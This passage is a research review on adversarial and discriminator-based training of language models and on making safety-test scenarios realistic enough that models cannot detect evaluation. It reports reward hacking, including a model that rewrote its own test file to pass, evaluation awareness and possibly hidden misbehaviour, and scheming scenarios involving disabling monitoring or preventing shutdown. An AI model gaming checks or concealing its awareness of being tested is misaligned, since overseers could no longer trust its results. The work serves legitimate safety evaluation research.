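The judge-trained models produced very long replies, repeated details of the conversation and added needless questions. Some put several alternative replies in brackets, presumably because one might match. Others copied recent lines word for word. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler exploits and added a reward based on length, but the model then developed others.

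These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5. That doesn't show that a stronger judge would solve the problem, because Gandhi and colleagues never trained a model against Opus 4.5. GMSD also agreed well with human ratings until networks were trained to optimize it.

The best results came from neither a judge nor a discriminator. The models in the last two rows learned to give a high probability to what people really said, so, as in diffusion training, every real example entered the loss directly. For the version with reasoning, training raised

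E_z[log p(y|x, z)],

where x is the conversation so far, y is the real reply and z is the model's reasoning. This average is never greater than log p(y|x), the quantity that matters, so raising it pushes up a lower limit on that quantity. Reasoning earns a reward only if it makes the real reply more probable.

These models were trained on the log-probabilities, which therefore favour them, so the human preferences are better evidence. A rate of 50% would mean that annotators had no preference. But the test covered only 100 conversations per model, and annotators judged which reply was more natural and appropriate, not which one a person had written.

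### From early text GANs to adversarial distillation

Researchers tried adversarial training on text soon after it succeeded with images. SeqGAN (2017) used reinforcement learning to do this, and other work from that year tried to make such training more stable. Wu and colleagues note that these methods mostly fell out of favour once large language models arrived. A discriminator's single score for a whole text gives little information about which words to change, whereas ordinary word prediction gives feedback on every word.

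Discriminators have since returned as a way to refine models that already write fluently. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these systems. One, GAD, uses a discriminator for distillation. A student model learns to produce answers that the discriminator can't tell from those of a stronger commercial model. This requires only the stronger model's answers, not its word probabilities, which companies often keep private. The standard of realism here is another model's writing, so the student would presumably learn that model's habits too. RARO, from 2025, trains a model to reason by competing with a critic, for tasks where no program can check the answer.

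### Combining a checkable reward with a discriminator

Damani and colleagues consider tasks where a program can check part of what matters. Tests can show that a corrected computer program works, for example, but not that the correction is one a programmer would want. Their method, called VARL, multiplies the two judgements:

R = C(y) · D(φ(y), x).

C(y) is 1 if the output y passes the check and 0 if it fails. D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person produced the output, given the task x. The function φ selects what the discriminator receives, for instance the model's answer without its reasoning.

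The average reward equals the share of outputs that pass multiplied by the discriminator's average score for those outputs. If a model passes 60% of the time and its passing outputs are indistinguishable from human ones, the best discriminator scores them 0.5 and the average reward is 0.3. A model gets almost nothing if it always passes but is always recognisable as a model, or if it writes exactly like a person but never passes.

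They tested the method on three tasks.

The model learned to fix bugs from 22,000 faulty programs, each with a correction written by a person. VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%. A model trained on the tests alone was about as accurate, but it tended to rewrite the whole program despite instructions not to. VARL's changes were about as small as people's. Training with the discriminator alone produced small changes but didn't improve accuracy.

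**Writing stories.** The examples were 25,000 popular stories from an online forum. Stories can't be tested the way programs can, so another language model served as the check by choosing between the generated story and a human one. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, made the final comparisons, in which VARL's stories won 22% of the time, up from 2% for the original model. Training on the first judge's preference alone did slightly better, but the stories became much more alike. More than half of these had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

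By the earlier formula, this difference in tone alone would let the optimal observer identify the source of a single story at least 70% of the time. Any one of these stories might still be believable and contain no phrase from a checklist. A discriminator can penalise the excess because it learns how often each tone occurs in each set.

In an arithmetic task, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned both its solution and the file that tested it, so it could cheat by changing the test. When trained on the test result alone, it cheated more than 96% of the time. With VARL, it cheated 1% of the time, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating under VARL increased early in training, then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work.

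The demonstrations for this last task came from another language model, o4-mini, and about 10% of them involved cheating. A model that imitated them perfectly would also have cheated about 10% of the time, so exact imitation can't explain the final rate of 1%. If cheating had been normal in the demonstrations, a discriminator trained on them would probably have given no protection against it.

The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, was a poor substitute for the discriminator. On the arithmetic task, it left the cheating almost unchanged at every strength tested, and on stories, even the strongest setting produced less human-like results than VARL. The penalty compares the models word by word, so it can miss a cheating answer that uses mostly ordinary words.

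When Damani and colleagues added the rewards instead of multiplying them, bug fixing hardly changed, but on the arithmetic task the model could still earn a reward for passing the altered test after the discriminator had detected the cheating.

### How much people still specify

VARL worked better on stories when researchers restricted what the discriminator could compare. With the full text, the discriminator relied heavily on length, and the generated stories kept swinging between longer and shorter. Damani and colleagues therefore had another language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the discriminator only the summaries. Training became more stable, but a clumsy sentence can't affect the reward if the summary doesn't reflect it.

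They describe this choice of features as one of the method's main limitations. Adversarial training was also still unstable, and they managed the instability through engineering without removing its cause. The method needs a fairly reliable check and a moderate number of good demonstrations. For many kinds of writing, a reliable check is harder to find than good demonstrations, and a language model's preference is a weak substitute because a generator can learn to exploit it.

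## How can test scenarios for language models be made realistic?

Developers test language models for safety before release, and many of these tests place the model in an invented situation. For example, a test might give the model a job at a fictional company and access to a file that controls how the company monitors it, to see whether the model turns the monitoring off. A realistic scenario could pass as a sample from the data distribution of deployment, meaning ordinary use by real people, and the most important observer is the model being tested.

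Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is a problem because the model may then behave differently. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which removing remarks about being in a test from a model's written reasoning led to more covert misbehaviour, and inserting them led to less. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may instead behave badly in a simulation because nothing it does there has consequences. It is unclear how large these effects usually are. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 largely separate tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

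### Measuring evaluation awareness

Li and colleagues gave 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five closed questions about it, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test:

P(eval) = (1/K) Σ v_k,

where K is the number of questions and v_k is 1 if the answer to question k points to a test and 0 otherwise.

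They summarise the results with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did best. An AUROC of 0.89 requires a total variation distance of at least about 0.53 between the two sets, so the optimal observer would identify the source of a single transcript at least 76% of the time.

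Some of this arises because chats make up about 76% of the test transcripts, compared with 56% of the real ones. In the remaining transcripts, models carry out longer tasks with tools. A rule that called every chat a test would score 0.60 from this difference alone.

The choice of questions also affects a model's measured ability. For each model, Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to test every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20, and kept the best combination. A fixed set of questions from earlier work understated some models' ability by up to 0.08.

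Another source of error is the model that wrote the replies in the real transcripts. In a separate experiment, this accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Every judge, regardless of its developer, rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a judge's AUROC can depend on which models appear in the real transcripts. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own model family or applying a small statistical correction.

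These scores measure what a model can do when asked, which may differ from what it does unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring evaluation awareness in open models and found that their results were barely correlated.

### Editing the scenarios by hand

In *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, Ivanov and moken (2025) tried to disguise tests from a benchmark by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming (covertly working against the people in charge). In a typical scenario, the model's instructions give it one goal, and it then finds a company memo revealing a conflicting goal. According to the memo, a monitoring system will shut the model down if it doesn't comply. The model has access to that system's configuration file.

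Ivanov and moken asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the probability that each scenario was a test. Its answers ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. For a varied set of their own real prompts, the answers were mostly between 0.10 and 0.35.

They first gave a language model the judge's reasons and had it rewrite the scenario to remove the suspicious features. After three to five rewrites, the judge still gave probabilities of 0.90 to 0.98, and the scenarios had changed so much that they hardly worked as tests.

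They then chose four kinds of edit for Claude to carry out:

- doubling the length with extra documents and chatter, and then doubling it again, to 8,000–12,000 tokens (word fragments)
- changing the user's goal partway through, so that the original conflict stood out less
- softening explicit dilemmas into milder trade-offs
- making the writing more human, with jargon, informal phrasing and occasional typing errors.

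With all four edits and two rounds of rewriting, the probability fell to between 0.80 and 0.90. Ivanov and moken give only this combined figure, so the size of each edit's effect is unknown. Further rounds lowered it to about 0.75–0.80, but by then the scenarios were no longer usable.

The judge's explanations suggest why these edits did so little. They included the contradiction between instructions in 97% of cases, the threats against the model in 89%, and the monitoring tools and other suspicious technical details in 83%. These are parts of the plot, and the test needs most of them. Ivanov and moken concluded that making such tests convincing would require removing deep structural cues, which probably means designing them differently from the start. One of them added, in a reply to a comment, that the judge stopped classifying the scenario as a test when they let the editor drop the conflict.

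One commenter warned against taking the stated probabilities literally. In the commenter's own experiments, which covered only a couple of environments, recent Claude models gave a 0.7 to 0.9 probability of a test for any environment they found unrealistic, then dropped to between 0.1 and 0.3 once it became realistic enough. A fall from 0.95 to 0.83 could be substantial progress towards that threshold. (Even taken literally, that fall cuts the odds of a test from 19:1 to about 5:1.) Another commenter objected that asking the question is strong evidence of a test, because ordinary users hardly ever ask it.

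### Probes inside the model

A probe avoids asking the question by reading the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing text. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their preferred version used pairs of examples in which the model is asked whether it is in a test and the answer is either yes or no. The difference between the average activations for the two answers gives a direction v. The score for a new prompt is

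(1/T) Σ h_t · v,

where T is the number of tokens and h_t holds the activations at token t. A high score means that the activations lean towards the "test" side.

This probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on a standard set of test and deployment excerpts, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone. Nguyen and colleagues then applied it to four collections of prompts for testing deception. It classified 100% of one collection as tests, 94.2% and 80.6% of two others, and 37.0% of the last, whose entries are short and resemble real situations.

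The probe is a learned measure, but not a discriminator in the strict sense. It was trained on answers to a question about testing rather than on real and invented scenarios, and nobody used its score to improve a scenario. Nguyen and colleagues only propose that a language model could revise prompts to get a better score.

Some evidence suggests that such revision would go wrong. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on a smaller Llama model in the usual way, with benchmark questions as the tests and chat messages as real use. When a language model rewrote real user requests in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. It classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests. A writer could therefore make this probe classify a test as real use just by removing the answer options.

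Training the probe on both kinds of prompt in both formats reduced its error on the rewritten requests to 7.2%. But the training and test prompts came from the same collections, so the improved probe may partly be detecting which collection a prompt came from. Devbunova's probes were also trained differently from the kind Nguyen and colleagues prefer, and the results don't show that models lack an internal representation of being in a test.

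### Rewriting scenarios until a model accepts them

In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a language model called the auditor invents a scenario from a short written instruction. The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, which checks each of the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if one looks implausible. Anthropic's researchers also edited the instructions by hand, for instance by adding specific names and places and moving opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation.

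On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%, the hand edits alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a model that mentioned testing in 20% of conversations would still mention it in about 10.5% with both. The figures count only verbalised awareness. Ivanov later commented that Petri's measures work well against verbalised awareness, but that asking models directly to classify the transcripts gives a less favourable result.

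Despite its name, the classifier is a language model following a prompt. It wasn't trained on examples of real and invented conversations, so it isn't strictly a discriminator either. Its verdict does change the scenarios, though, and as a side effect, some models missed the better-hidden opportunities for misbehaviour. The test then couldn't measure whether those models would take them.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) optimised the scenarios much harder. For every turn, Petri's auditor writes four candidate messages. A copy of the tested model criticises each one, the auditor revises it, and the copy picks whichever of the original and the revision looks more like real use. After two rounds of this, the four winners compete in a knockout tournament.

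To measure realism, another copy of the tested model compares the full test transcript with a real one. The realism win rate is how often it ranks the test transcript as more realistic, so 50% would mean it picks each equally often.

| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, after optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
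| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The same model guides the rewriting and judges the result, so the auditor may partly have learned to exploit that judge, as generators have done with other language-model judges. However, verbalised awareness of being tested also fell, and other models scored that. The judge doesn't learn from the new scenarios, so this is optimisation against a fixed measure rather than adversarial training.

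The scenarios also drifted from their original purpose, especially with GPT-5.5. Only about 9% of its critiques took the test's purpose into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The gains in realism remained when Ahlqvist and colleagues counted only the scenarios that had kept their original purpose.

### Borrowing material from real use

Developers can also replace invented details with real ones. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), tool definitions and program code. They used these to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat on programming tasks with an impossible requirement. The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

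Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, imitated the tools and instructions of Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant. They then took tasks from their institute's use of Claude Code and ran them in the imitation. When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, most models did slightly worse than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could recognise scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

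Souly and colleagues distinguish a model's awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as a fake-looking tool result, from awareness that comes from the task. Real material mainly helps with the environment. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, Kissane and colleagues found a win rate near zero even with real material. Rewriting the plot raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding real material to the new plot raised it only to 19.3%.

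A dramatic task can make even real use look like a test. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated those with harmful requests as the least realistic. Accurate details can have the same effect. Hobbhahn describes a test about the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model being tested rejected the scenario as implausible because it didn't accept that names like o4 or o5 could exist, so the testers had to change the scenario to fit its false beliefs. To seem realistic to a model, a scenario has to match the model's idea of real use, which can differ from actual use.

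### Could a measure of test realism be reliable?

A safe test must not let the model do serious harm, but a useful deployment gives the model some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. More realistic details in the scenario wouldn't remove this difference. A capable model with hidden aims could look for it and misbehave only in situations too dangerous for any tester to set up.

Realism is also hard to measure before release, because there are no records of the new model in real use. Testers have to use conversations with older models or a simulated deployment, which is itself a test.

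Some alignment researchers expect a robust measure of realism to be very hard to find, because it would nearly solve the larger problem of hidden misbehaviour. Developers could optimise scenarios against the measure until the model couldn't distinguish them from real use. They could then train the model in those scenarios and penalise every bad action they recognised, leaving mainly those too rare to appear or too subtle to identify.

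This is a strong argument against treating any current score as proof that a model isn't deceiving its testers, but a weaker one against improving the tests, because current models have limited abilities and many of their faults don't involve deception. Souly and colleagues add that suspicion caused by the task does less damage if the same tasks occur in deployment, since the model would be equally suspicious there.

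Ahlqvist and colleagues found that even partial realism changes what the tests reveal. In ordinary Petri tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse openly harmful requests, but in the more realistic versions it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, a fault the ordinary tests had not revealed. GPT-5.5 looked less dangerous in the realistic versions. Much of its worrying behaviour in the ordinary tests had been drastic action, such as emailing a regulator when no human was available. The realistic scenarios included someone it could reach, and it raised its concerns with them instead.

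More realism doesn't always change the result. In Kissane and colleagues' programming tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often with real material as without it. The researchers suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain whether they are in a test or in real use, and a win rate of 32.8% is consistent with that. Hobbhahn worries that each new method could make evaluation awareness less visible without making it less common. Asking a model directly doesn't settle this, because a model that wanted to hide its awareness could deliberately give the wrong answer.
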